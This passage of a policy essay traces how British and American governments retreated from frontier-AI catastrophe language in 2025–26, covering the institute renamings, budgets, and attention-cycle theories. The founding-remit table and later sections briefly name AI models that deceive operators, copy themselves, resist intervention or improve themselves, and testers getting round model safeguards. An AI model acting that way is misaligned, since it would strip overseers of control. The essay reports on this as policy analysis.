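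Tasioulas and colleagues called the summit a missed opportunity and accused the leading democracies of failing in their responsibility to agree a common approach. But they thought the move away from Bletchley's safety "rhetoric" was "welcome", because its focus on existential threats had crowded out human rights, sustainability and the future of work. They called the existential danger "supposed", but did not argue that it is small.

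They also argued that if Vance wanted fair markets, as he said, he should support strong competition law, and that if he wanted AI to help workers, he should support unions and labour protections. In their view, a policy centred on workers also requires giving up AI safety as the overarching aim of regulation. Kamala Harris had made a milder version of this complaint in London in 2023.

The focus on frontier risk therefore had opponents who wanted more regulation as well as opponents who wanted less. The Paris statement, which has passages on jobs, inequality and energy, is closer to what those who wanted more regulation were after, and Vance refused to sign it. Deregulation can't be the only reason the statement doesn't mention catastrophe.

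## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

Britain took the word "safety" out of its institute's name three days after the Paris summit ended, and the United States followed in June 2025. The British institute kept its work on catastrophic risk, and most of the work it dropped was on bias. Its American counterpart kept testing models, but it had always been poorly funded, and by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing.

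### Peter Kyle's announcement and letter

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the change would help "unleash AI and grow the economy", but promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who had led the institute since it was a taskforce under Sunak, said its focus "from the start has been on security".

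If the institute's work was not going to change, the new name was meant for outsiders. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) thought the government was aligning itself with Trump. The timing is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't prove it.

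Meyer also thought the institute had stopped looking at the danger of AI "running amok". He had reason to, since the press release mentioned only weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. But in Munich Kyle said the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", though he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" in the same speech.

Kyle (2025) gave a fuller account ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the institute would study how AI could help people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

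Kyle also reported "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He thought the risk had grown since the summer of 2023. Claims about the size of the risk are rare in the documents from the retreat.

Near the end, Kyle turned to loss of control. He cited Bengio's scientific report, which the Paris signatories had not mentioned two weeks earlier, and wrote that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves". He added that ministers did not know the full extent of these risks but could not "afford to ignore them". *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament on the same day, repeated the passage almost word for word.

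Kyle's statement to Parliament covered loss of control in one paragraph. He assigned no team or money to it, though he gave crime its own team, and he did not mention the law on AI developers that Labour had promised. Still, a minister who only wanted to please Washington, or who thought loss of control was science fiction, would have had no obvious reason to include the paragraph.

### The remit before and after

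When the UK government founded the institute in November 2023, ministers listed four areas for its first tests: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and loss of control. They also wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". The table compares their list with Kyle's letter.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle's letter, February 2025 |
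|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Help with biology, chemistry and acquiring weapons | Kept |
| Cyber-attack | Help with cyber-crime | Kept, with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Other crime | No separate entry | New criminal misuse team |
| Persuasion and disinformation | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Listed | Excluded by name |
| Privacy, psychological harm, effects on democracy | Listed | Not mentioned |
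| Safeguards and the security of model weights | Listed | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Models that deceive operators, copy themselves or resist intervention; AI that helps build stronger AI | One paragraph, in general terms |
| Open and closed models | Both | Both, from any country |

Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The team had focussed on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control from the start, but its founding remit was broader. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would join as a research director to lead its work on societal impacts. Meyer points out that it had also invited grant applications on the subject.

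The AI Security Institute's staff kept working on some of the subjects Kyle's letter left out. The institute has since published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, and it has continued to test safeguards. In December 2025 it released its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent.

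The institute's staff also looked at loss of control. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that they found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model showed harmful behaviour spontaneously. The institute still wanted to track these capabilities early.

The British institute's remit became narrower, but no weaker as a response to the fear of catastrophe. Kyle explicitly removed bias, which had little to do with that fear. But he also added ordinary crime, and work on fraud leaves less time for pandemics or rogue models.

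### Complaints about the security label

People concerned about bias had the strongest grounds for complaint. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to see bias and discrimination as "a priority concern", and that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed. In his letter and statement, Kyle answered that his department dealt with them through its work on AI assurance (ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly) and a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

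This answers only part of the complaint. The programme supports the development of remedies for bias, but the founding plan was for government scientists to test the most advanced models for bias before and after release, and Kyle did not give that job to anyone else. A minister can reasonably decide that a small team of scarce specialists should work on bioweapons first, but that is a decision to do less about bias, and Kyle did not present it as one.

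Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected to the British institute's plan to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf (2025) took this as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence. She argued that such models are themselves a security risk because they are open to cyber-attack and adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would clear the models before they were ready, and she wanted the testers insulated from partnerships with industry.

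The government announced the renaming in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI in public services. A different government unit made the agreement, but the same ministers were responsible for that unit and the institute. Kyle described the defence work more narrowly than Khlaaf did, as assessing the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI. He did not address the question of independence. In December 2025 the testers reported that they could get round the safeguards of every system they had tested, so there is little sign so far that they have been lenient with the companies.

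### Howard Lutnick's "demonstrable risks"

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST. He was much harsher about the past than Kyle had been. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd, because the institute's agreements with companies were voluntary. He also gave national security as the reason for the new centre's tests.

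Lutnick gave the centre six tasks. It would help industry write voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for national security risks, and compare American AI systems with foreign ones. It would also search adversaries' systems for backdoors and hidden foreign influence, and work on test methods with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others. Finally, it would represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

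The sixth task can conflict with the second. If the centre finds that a model is dangerous, foreign governments gain an argument for the regulation that the centre is supposed to resist. Its staff can still test models honestly, but they have a reason to keep quiet about alarming results.

Lutnick wanted tests to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Read strictly, that excludes dangers nobody can yet show in a test, including most of what people fear about losing control of future systems. Kyle had treated ignorance about such risks as a reason to study them. Lutnick may only have been asking for evidence, as any scientist would, and his wording didn't rule out all work on loss of control, because a tester can demonstrate that a model deceives its users.

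Most early observers saw little change. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His group had reason to be encouraging because it wanted the testing to survive, but he was mostly right for the first year.

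### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026, the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with that company. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then also became acting director.

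In May, White House officials told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out Trump's new order on testing frontier models. The centre's testing continued in private. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes the struggle behind these orders. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in judging models after Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could carry out cyber-attacks. Some of their colleagues thought Cairncross was taking over the centre's job.

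The centre stopped publishing reports just as senior officials were becoming more worried about what AI could do. Anyone who measured official concern by the number of public reports would have wrongly concluded that concern was falling.

Transformer's sources also said in July that testing and research continued, and that the staff still included Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But few people in power were listening to the staff. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, the centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier but had little influence on the decision.

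On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and was publishing nothing, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Toh's complaint resembles Birtwistle's, but it is stronger in the American case because the public could no longer follow the weapons and cyber tests either.

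### Money, staff, access and publications

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Roughly $80–90 million a year in 2026 | $10 million a year before and after the 2025 renaming, plus a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | 23 technical researchers in early 2024; over three times the American number in July 2026 | Under a third of the British number in July 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary; tests began by early 2024 | Voluntary; OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden years, with Google, Microsoft and xAI added later |
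| Published work | Continued after the renaming | Continued after the renaming, then stopped in June 2026 |

The British budget in the table is inferred from two comparisons with American funding. AP puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer also counts half of a two-year federal loan, which brings the American figure to $15 million, and puts British funding at almost six times that, or a little under $90 million.

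The American figure is more certain. Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its low funding therefore dates from Biden's presidency and can't be a result of the retreat. By July 2026, members of both parties supported giving it more. The House science committee had unanimously approved a bill that included $20 million a year for the centre, and the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought it would need closer to $100 million. In October 2026, the British government promised its institute an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

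Both institutes depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. That may partly reflect American secrecy, since testers can pass on findings in private. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. The government did not deny this in its reply, reported in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, but said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

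In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department and moved the British institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when ministers reorganise them at random. But the institute's leaders had gained influence. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had also been the prime minister's AI adviser since August 2025.

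### How much a name shows

The American centre's second renaming helps in judging how much to read into the first. In late September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because the new term better captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" (order quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

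Researchers use "superintelligence" for the kind of AI they most fear losing control of, but Trump meant it as advertising. His order defined the term as the same technologies that federal law already called artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The centre tested models through both name changes, though someone who knew only the names would think it had stopped caring about dangerous AI in 2025 and taken up the most dangerous kind in 2026.

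The new names are some evidence of a shift in policy, because each came with a new remit. The British institute dropped its work on bias and the American one was given the task of resisting foreign regulation, both of which were real changes. But what the staff worked on is better evidence of whether officials still believed in catastrophic risk, and it suggests that they did, most clearly in Britain.

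An institute can also continue its work because it already has staff and promised funding, whatever ministers think. That would explain why the British tests continued through 2025, but not why Kyle chose to write a paragraph on loss of control.

The institute's founding paper of 2023 suggested tracking whether AI could help to build more powerful AI. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, 21 months after "security" replaced "safety" in the institute's name, its staff warned that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

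## First view: official concern faded with public attention

The simplest explanation of the retreat is that officials worried about an AI catastrophe in 2023 because everyone around them was talking about it, and stopped worrying when people moved on to other subjects.

ChatGPT had already let millions of people try a capable AI system when OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. The open letter asking for a pause followed that spring, as did the extinction statement. By June British ministers were planning a summit. GPT-4 gave ministers some evidence of how fast the technology was improving, but the biggest change since the winter was how often they heard about the danger, and from whom. No catastrophe came, and by early 2025 the letter and the statement were no longer news.

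A change in public attention would explain both why officials took up frontier AI risk in 2023 and why they had retreated from it by February 2025. If their language followed their beliefs instead, something must have persuaded them in the spring of 2023 that the danger was serious, and something else must have persuaded them by February 2025 that it was not. It is hard to identify either discovery. A change in attention requires no discovery, and it doesn't require anyone to have lied. A minister can be sincerely frightened by what she has just read and be absorbed in something else a year later.

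The quiet months after Bletchley also fit this view, since they could easily make people lose interest. Officials who relaxed because nothing had happened were losing interest rather than learning, because the quiet gave them little reason to change their minds about the risk. The hypothetical minister who puts the risk at one in fifty over twenty years expects, if the risk is spread evenly, about a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in any given year. She would have been almost certain that fifteen months would pass without one, so her estimate should barely change when they do.

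### The issue-attention cycle

The theory comes from *Up and Down with Ecology*, by the American economist Anthony Downs (1972). Gupta (2015) notes that Downs wrote it soon after the first Earth Day, when Americans were increasingly worried about the environment. He argued that the public's sense of crisis mostly follows a cycle of "heightening public interest and then increasing boredom with major issues", and depends less on changes in the problem itself. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists his five stages, which the table shows alongside the nearest events in AI policy.

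| Stage | What happens | Nearest events for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention | Before November 2022 |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | The public takes fright and expects a quick solution | ChatGPT, November 2022, to Bletchley, November 2023 |
| Realising the costs of significant progress | People see that a solution would take money and sacrifice | Ministers in Seoul put off risk thresholds, May 2024; the American reporting rule is still a draft, September 2024 |
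| Gradual decline of public interest | People grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over | Trump's revocation, the Paris summit and the first renaming, January and February 2025 |
| Post-problem | Attention is low, with occasional revivals, and bodies founded during the alarm carry on | The renamed institutes keep testing models from 2025 |

The first row fits well. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites a study of five major American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, which found that most of their AI coverage was about business and technology. AI coverage also came from few people. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites research that found one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles on AI that four British and American outlets published over 11 years. When so few people cover a subject, a shift in their interests can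 greatly change the coverage.

Downs's account fits 2024 less well. He thought people become discouraged when they see how much they would have to give up, as drivers might when they learn what clean air would require of them. Nobody asked the public to give up anything for AI safety. The American reporting duty applied to at most 15 companies, and the British institute cost little by government standards. If anyone was discouraged in 2024 by what they would have to give up, it was developers and the ministers who wanted their investment.

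Some of the dates also don't fit this view. Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, when the public should still have been alarmed. In Seoul, the leaders left catastrophe out of their declaration one day before their ministers described it in detail, and public interest can't have collapsed and recovered overnight.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it met three conditions: most people do not suffer from it themselves, the arrangements that cause it also benefit the majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold an audience. Frontier AI met the first condition in 2023, since no one had yet suffered a catastrophe. It met the second because chatbots were useful and their makers hoped to grow rich. Whether it met the third is doubtful, because companies kept releasing new models and each release gave journalists a reason to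 return to the subject.

### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, asked why governments act on an idea after ignoring it for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three streams that mostly flow separately: the problems officials have noticed, the policies specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning elections, appointments and the national mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it seldom stays open long.

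In 2023, GPT-4 and the letters led officials to see frontier AI risk as a problem. Testing models for dangerous abilities, which researchers had already been working on, gave them a possible policy. Sunak provided the political support by taking up the companies' suggestion that Britain could lead a summit.

Kingdon gave several reasons why policy windows close. The event that opened one may drop out of the news, the people in power may change, or officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, as a minister who had just founded an institute and signed a declaration could easily have felt. Only the first reason is about fading attention. Kingdon's theory also doesn't require officials to change their beliefs when a window closes, because someone can believe in a danger for years while waiting for the next chance to act on it.

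Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gives similar advice to people who work on AI safety policy. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she writes that "policymaker interest in AI safety has waxed and waned dramatically", and cites the change from Bletchley to Paris as the best illustration. She advises having policies ready for when interest returns, perhaps after a "stunning new capability or a high-profile AI failure".

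Whittlestone describes the pattern that the attention theory predicts, but the possible causes she lists are changes in government, "shifting urgency around competing priorities" and "an increased sense of competitiveness around AI progress", not fading public attention. A change of government means that different people were speaking, and the other two causes are changes of priority, which can happen while attention stays high. Her account is therefore good evidence that interest fell, but poor evidence that it fell because the public had stopped paying attention.

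Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied the shocks that put a problem on the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997) he examined hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, it is concentrated in a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

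ChatGPT's release was sudden, and ministers heard of it when everyone else did. But while anyone can see the damage from an oil spill on a beach, people who used ChatGPT in 2023 saw a program that wrote essays. They had to rely on experts, who disagreed, to judge whether its successors might be deadly. Alarm that depends on expert warnings is probably easier to lose, but it can also return without a disaster. In September 2026, three senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, and sources quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) said the main motive was one Anthropic researcher's resignation and his warning about extinction.

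### Did attention fall first?

If officials followed the public, public attention to AI catastrophe should have fallen before they dropped the subject, or at least at the same time. The four counts that bear on this cover AI in general, or all its risks together, so they can only limit how much attention to catastrophe might have changed.

| What researchers counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
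|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* articles that mention both AI and risk | 0.31% of articles in 2016 | 7.70% in 2025 |
| Company annual reports that mention AI risk | 9.8% in 2023 | 41.2% in 2025 |
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | 1,557 in 2023 | 1,889 in 2024 |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 131 in 2023 | 102 in 2025 |

The newspaper figures come from Shen (2026), *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* She took 387,051 articles published from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained at least one term from a list of AI words and one from a list of risk words. The share of articles that passed this filter rose most sharply after 2022. The filter is crude, since an article about an AI company's share price could pass it. But the share would probably not have reached 7.70 per cent in 2025 if the newspaper's journalists had lost interest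 in what might go wrong with AI.

Shen then used software to find recurring themes in these articles and matched them to seven types of AI risk. Four types came up often enough for her to track from day to day: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm. The type that would include loss of control, which covers failures of the AI systems themselves, was not one of them. (Help with building weapons would come under malicious use, so catastrophe may not be missing altogether.)

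Swedish newspapers show something similar. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders classified the risks discussed in articles on AI. The number of articles rose sharply starting in January 2023. Articles on short-term risks increased most, while those on long-term risks, such as one accusing AI companies of playing "Russian roulette", increased only modestly. Most of the articles made no central argument about risk.

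This is hard to reconcile with the view that public alarm drove governments to act in 2023. In these two samples, interest in AI surged, but only a small part of it concerned catastrophe. Ministers may have been influenced by the attention of a few scientists and company heads, several of whom they met in person. Counting newspaper articles would not detect a change in that attention.

Companies wrote much more about AI risk during the retreat than before it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) puts the share of annual reports that mention it at 9.8 per cent in 2023, 30.4 per cent in 2024 and 41.2 per cent (643 of 1,561) in 2025. Annual reports are mostly about a company's own prospects, so the mentions are probably more about lawsuits and hackers than about extinction.

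Legislators did not lose interest either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual collection of statistics on AI, shows that mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislatures rose by 21.3 per cent in 2024. Of the four counts, only the number of witnesses in Congress fell. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023 and was 102 in 2025, which was 22 per cent lower than in 2023 but more than five times the 2022 figure. Across 2017 to 2025, the largest groups of witnesses spoke about general AI governance (113 witnesses) and national security and defence (74), and most witnesses had not come to discuss catastrophe. State legislatures passed 150 AI-related bills in 2025, against fewer than ten in 2020.

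Attention to AI as a whole therefore did not fall before the retreat, and on most measures it rose throughout. Attention to catastrophic risk may still have fallen. For example, a newspaper could have run 100 articles on AI risk in 2023, 20 of them about catastrophe, and 300 in 2025, 15 of them about catastrophe. Its coverage of AI risk would have tripled while its coverage of catastrophe fell by a quarter. The four counts cannot show whether something like this happened, or whether it happened before Trump's revocation or the Paris summit.

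Even a well-timed fall in attention would be hard to interpret, because governments make news as well as react to it. Nisbet (2006) explains waves of media attention partly by where officials are debating an issue and how hard interested parties lobby the press. Shen found that the peaks in her misinformation series came mainly from news about policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. A summit on catastrophe brings hundreds of journalists to write about the subject. If there were fewer articles about catastrophe in 2024, one reason may be that no government held another summit like Bletchley.

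### What individual legislators said

The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* found 501 speeches in 40 British parliamentary sessions that had AI in their titles between December 2022 and April 2024. Data protection and healthcare were prominent among the subjects, even though the period includes the Bletchley summit.

Backbenchers kept raising the risk of catastrophe after ministers had mostly stopped. On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where debates end without a vote (Parallel Parliament, 2025). One member read out the 2023 extinction statement and insisted that it was "not scaremongering", according to the extract in Parallel Parliament's *Julie Minns*. The following month, a member of the House of Lords asked about superintelligent AI. According to the summary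 in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government answered that people still disagree about what superintelligence means and whether anyone can build it, and that the AI Security Institute helps ministers to identify emerging risks. The government neither invited further discussion nor ruled out the danger.

American legislators were also still discussing frontier AI risk. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a state might lose control of a superintelligent system. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* also quotes Dusty Johnson, a Republican, who suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

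For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blogger used one AI model to search for every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score them. About 20 members seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and several of those worried only about losing a race to China. The search found no substantial quotations on AI for 151 members. The blogger admits that the scores are noisy, and one member made the list partly because of a 2023 podcast. Still, the result suggests that most of Congress had no strong belief about AI catastrophe that could have faded. One exception was Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, who argued that even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

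### Worry and votes

Polls can measure how worried people are about AI, or how much it matters to them compared with other issues. One can change without the other. Most people would tell a pollster they are worried about house fires, but few of them think about fires on an ordinary day.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said "more concerned" was 38 per cent in 2022, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. Worry rose in the year of the alarm and then stayed up, through the months when officials were dropping the subject. If officials' concern had tracked the public's, they would still have been concerned in 2025. (Pew's question is about AI in daily life, and people may have had their jobs or their children's homework in mind.)

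The 2026 midterm elections show that voters can worry about an issue that has little influence on their vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports a post-election survey by Brent Buchanan's Republican polling firm, Cygnal, in which AI came last among the things that had driven people's vote, at one per cent. Mills also reports that the same voters ranked AI companies with health insurers and drug makers as industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

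Exit polls seem to contradict him. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that most voters expected AI to do more harm than good.

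The most likely explanation is that the pollsters asked different questions. A voter can truthfully name the economy as the one issue that decided her vote, and still call data centres a major factor when asked about them separately. The economy topped the CBS News (2026) list of most important issues. The low figure is the better guide to how much a politician risks by ignoring AI in general.

Little of this worry was about catastrophe. In August 2026 survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres, and 65 per cent opposed having one built in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports the reasons they gave in their own words: 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, 13 per cent distrust of AI and its makers, and 10 per cent utility bills. Voters supported limits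 on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots that November, but a politician could please them without having any opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

This partly supports the attention theory, because officials who dropped frontier risk in 2025 had little to fear from voters, few of whom had ever made it their chief concern. But pressure from voters was probably also weak in 2023, when officials took the subject up, so it is a poor explanation for the change.

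### Beliefs that decide nothing

The main objection to this whole account is the invented minister, who stops talking about the danger but goes on believing in it.

A defender of the account can accept this and still argue that the belief explains very little. If ministers act on the danger only while journalists are asking about it, then attention explains what they do. An official who says in private that AI might kill everyone, and then spends two years on planning law and data centres, may be sincere, but press coverage would be a better guide to her next decision than her beliefs.

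This is a good reply, and the history of government agencies gives it some support. Peters and Hogwood found that agencies commonly outlast the excitement that created them, so the British institute's continued testing of models after 2023 does not prove that belief was still guiding decisions. They coded 2,071 events from 1933 to 1982 in which the American federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, and the peaks came during or just after the height of public concern. In the areas where they could compare, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it.

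They also found that the government more often replaced an organisation with a similar one than abolished it outright. In commerce, for example, replacements made up 38 per cent of the events in the 1930s, when the New Deal was creating new bodies, and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Renaming the two AI institutes and adjusting their tasks is a mild form of replacement. One would expect such changes after a burst of attention, whatever ministers believed.

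Inertia can explain why officials kept existing policies, but not why they took new steps. Biden's officials proposed their permanent reporting rule when, on this view, they should have been losing interest, and Kyle chose to raise loss of control with Parliament in the month of the Paris summit. News coverage didn't force them to act, which suggests they were still concerned about the risk.

A defender of the attention theory can fairly object that both acts required little commitment. But so did the Bletchley declaration, and by that standard it isn't evidence of what officials believed in 2023. In that case, there may have been very little official concern to fade.

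## Second view: the officials who believed in the risk lost office

A second explanation of the retreat is that the leaders who had warned of catastrophe left office, and their successors had never shared the worry. Rishi Sunak left in July 2024 and Joe Biden in January 2025. On this view, the retreat didn't require anyone to change their mind about the risk.

This view fits the United States best. Within weeks of Biden signing his order, Trump promised to cancel it. His party put the pledge in its platform, and he cancelled the order on the day he took office. His inauguration is enough to explain the timing, without any test result or drop in newspaper coverage.

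Much else in American AI policy survived the change of president. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) traced the controls on selling advanced chips to China from Trump's first term through four expansions under Biden, and expected Trump to simplify them, not drop them. They thought the most notable early change was in framing, with Trump's officials avoiding the word "safety". This combination is what one would expect if both parties wanted to stay ahead of China but only Biden's officials feared a catastrophe, or if both administrations thought the danger about equally large but only Biden's talked about it.

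### Who drove the turn

In Britain, the turn toward frontier AI risk depended on a handful of people. Sunak had been prime minister for a few weeks when ChatGPT appeared, and Ritchie and colleagues think his Silicon Valley connections prepared him to respond. Michelle Donelan was the minister responsible, Ian Hogarth ran the taskforce, and Matt Clifford prepared the summit. In Washington, the leading figures were Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department collected the developers' reports. All the politicians among them were out of government by the end of January 2025.

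The officials' loss of office doesn't show whether they had believed in the danger or whether they still do. Each government's actions in its last year suggest that it was still worried but in no hurry to act. In February 2024, Sunak's ministers went further towards regulation than they had at Bletchley. They wrote that all countries would "in time, want to place targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable systems, though they saw no need to do so yet. Biden's officials drafted their permanent reporting rule that September.

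The language began to change at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before either man left office, which counts against this view. A defender can reply that ministers there still described the dangers in detail, and that adding growth to an agenda is a much smaller step than revoking an order or renaming an institute, steps that all came after Trump's inauguration.

This reply works for the United States, but Britain is a problem for it. Labour took power in July 2024 and kept the AI Safety Institute's name for seven months. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, changed it 25 days after Trump took office. Rachovitsa describes Britain's turn in 2025 as an alignment with America's new priorities, and the dates fit that explanation better than one based on the British election. A change of power in Washington may therefore explain both retreats. If so, British ministers changed their language to suit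 an ally, which they could have done whatever they or their predecessors believed about the risk.

### Leaders and staff who stayed

Some people who held office both in 2023 and during the retreat changed their language too. The clearest example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* that September, she read the extinction statement in full to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023). She warned that AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated" and saw "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She also proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the IPCC, which assesses climate science for governments.

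Seventeen months later she went to the Paris summit with a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, and the EU signed a statement that did not mention catastrophe. She held the same job both times, so a change of official can't explain the difference.

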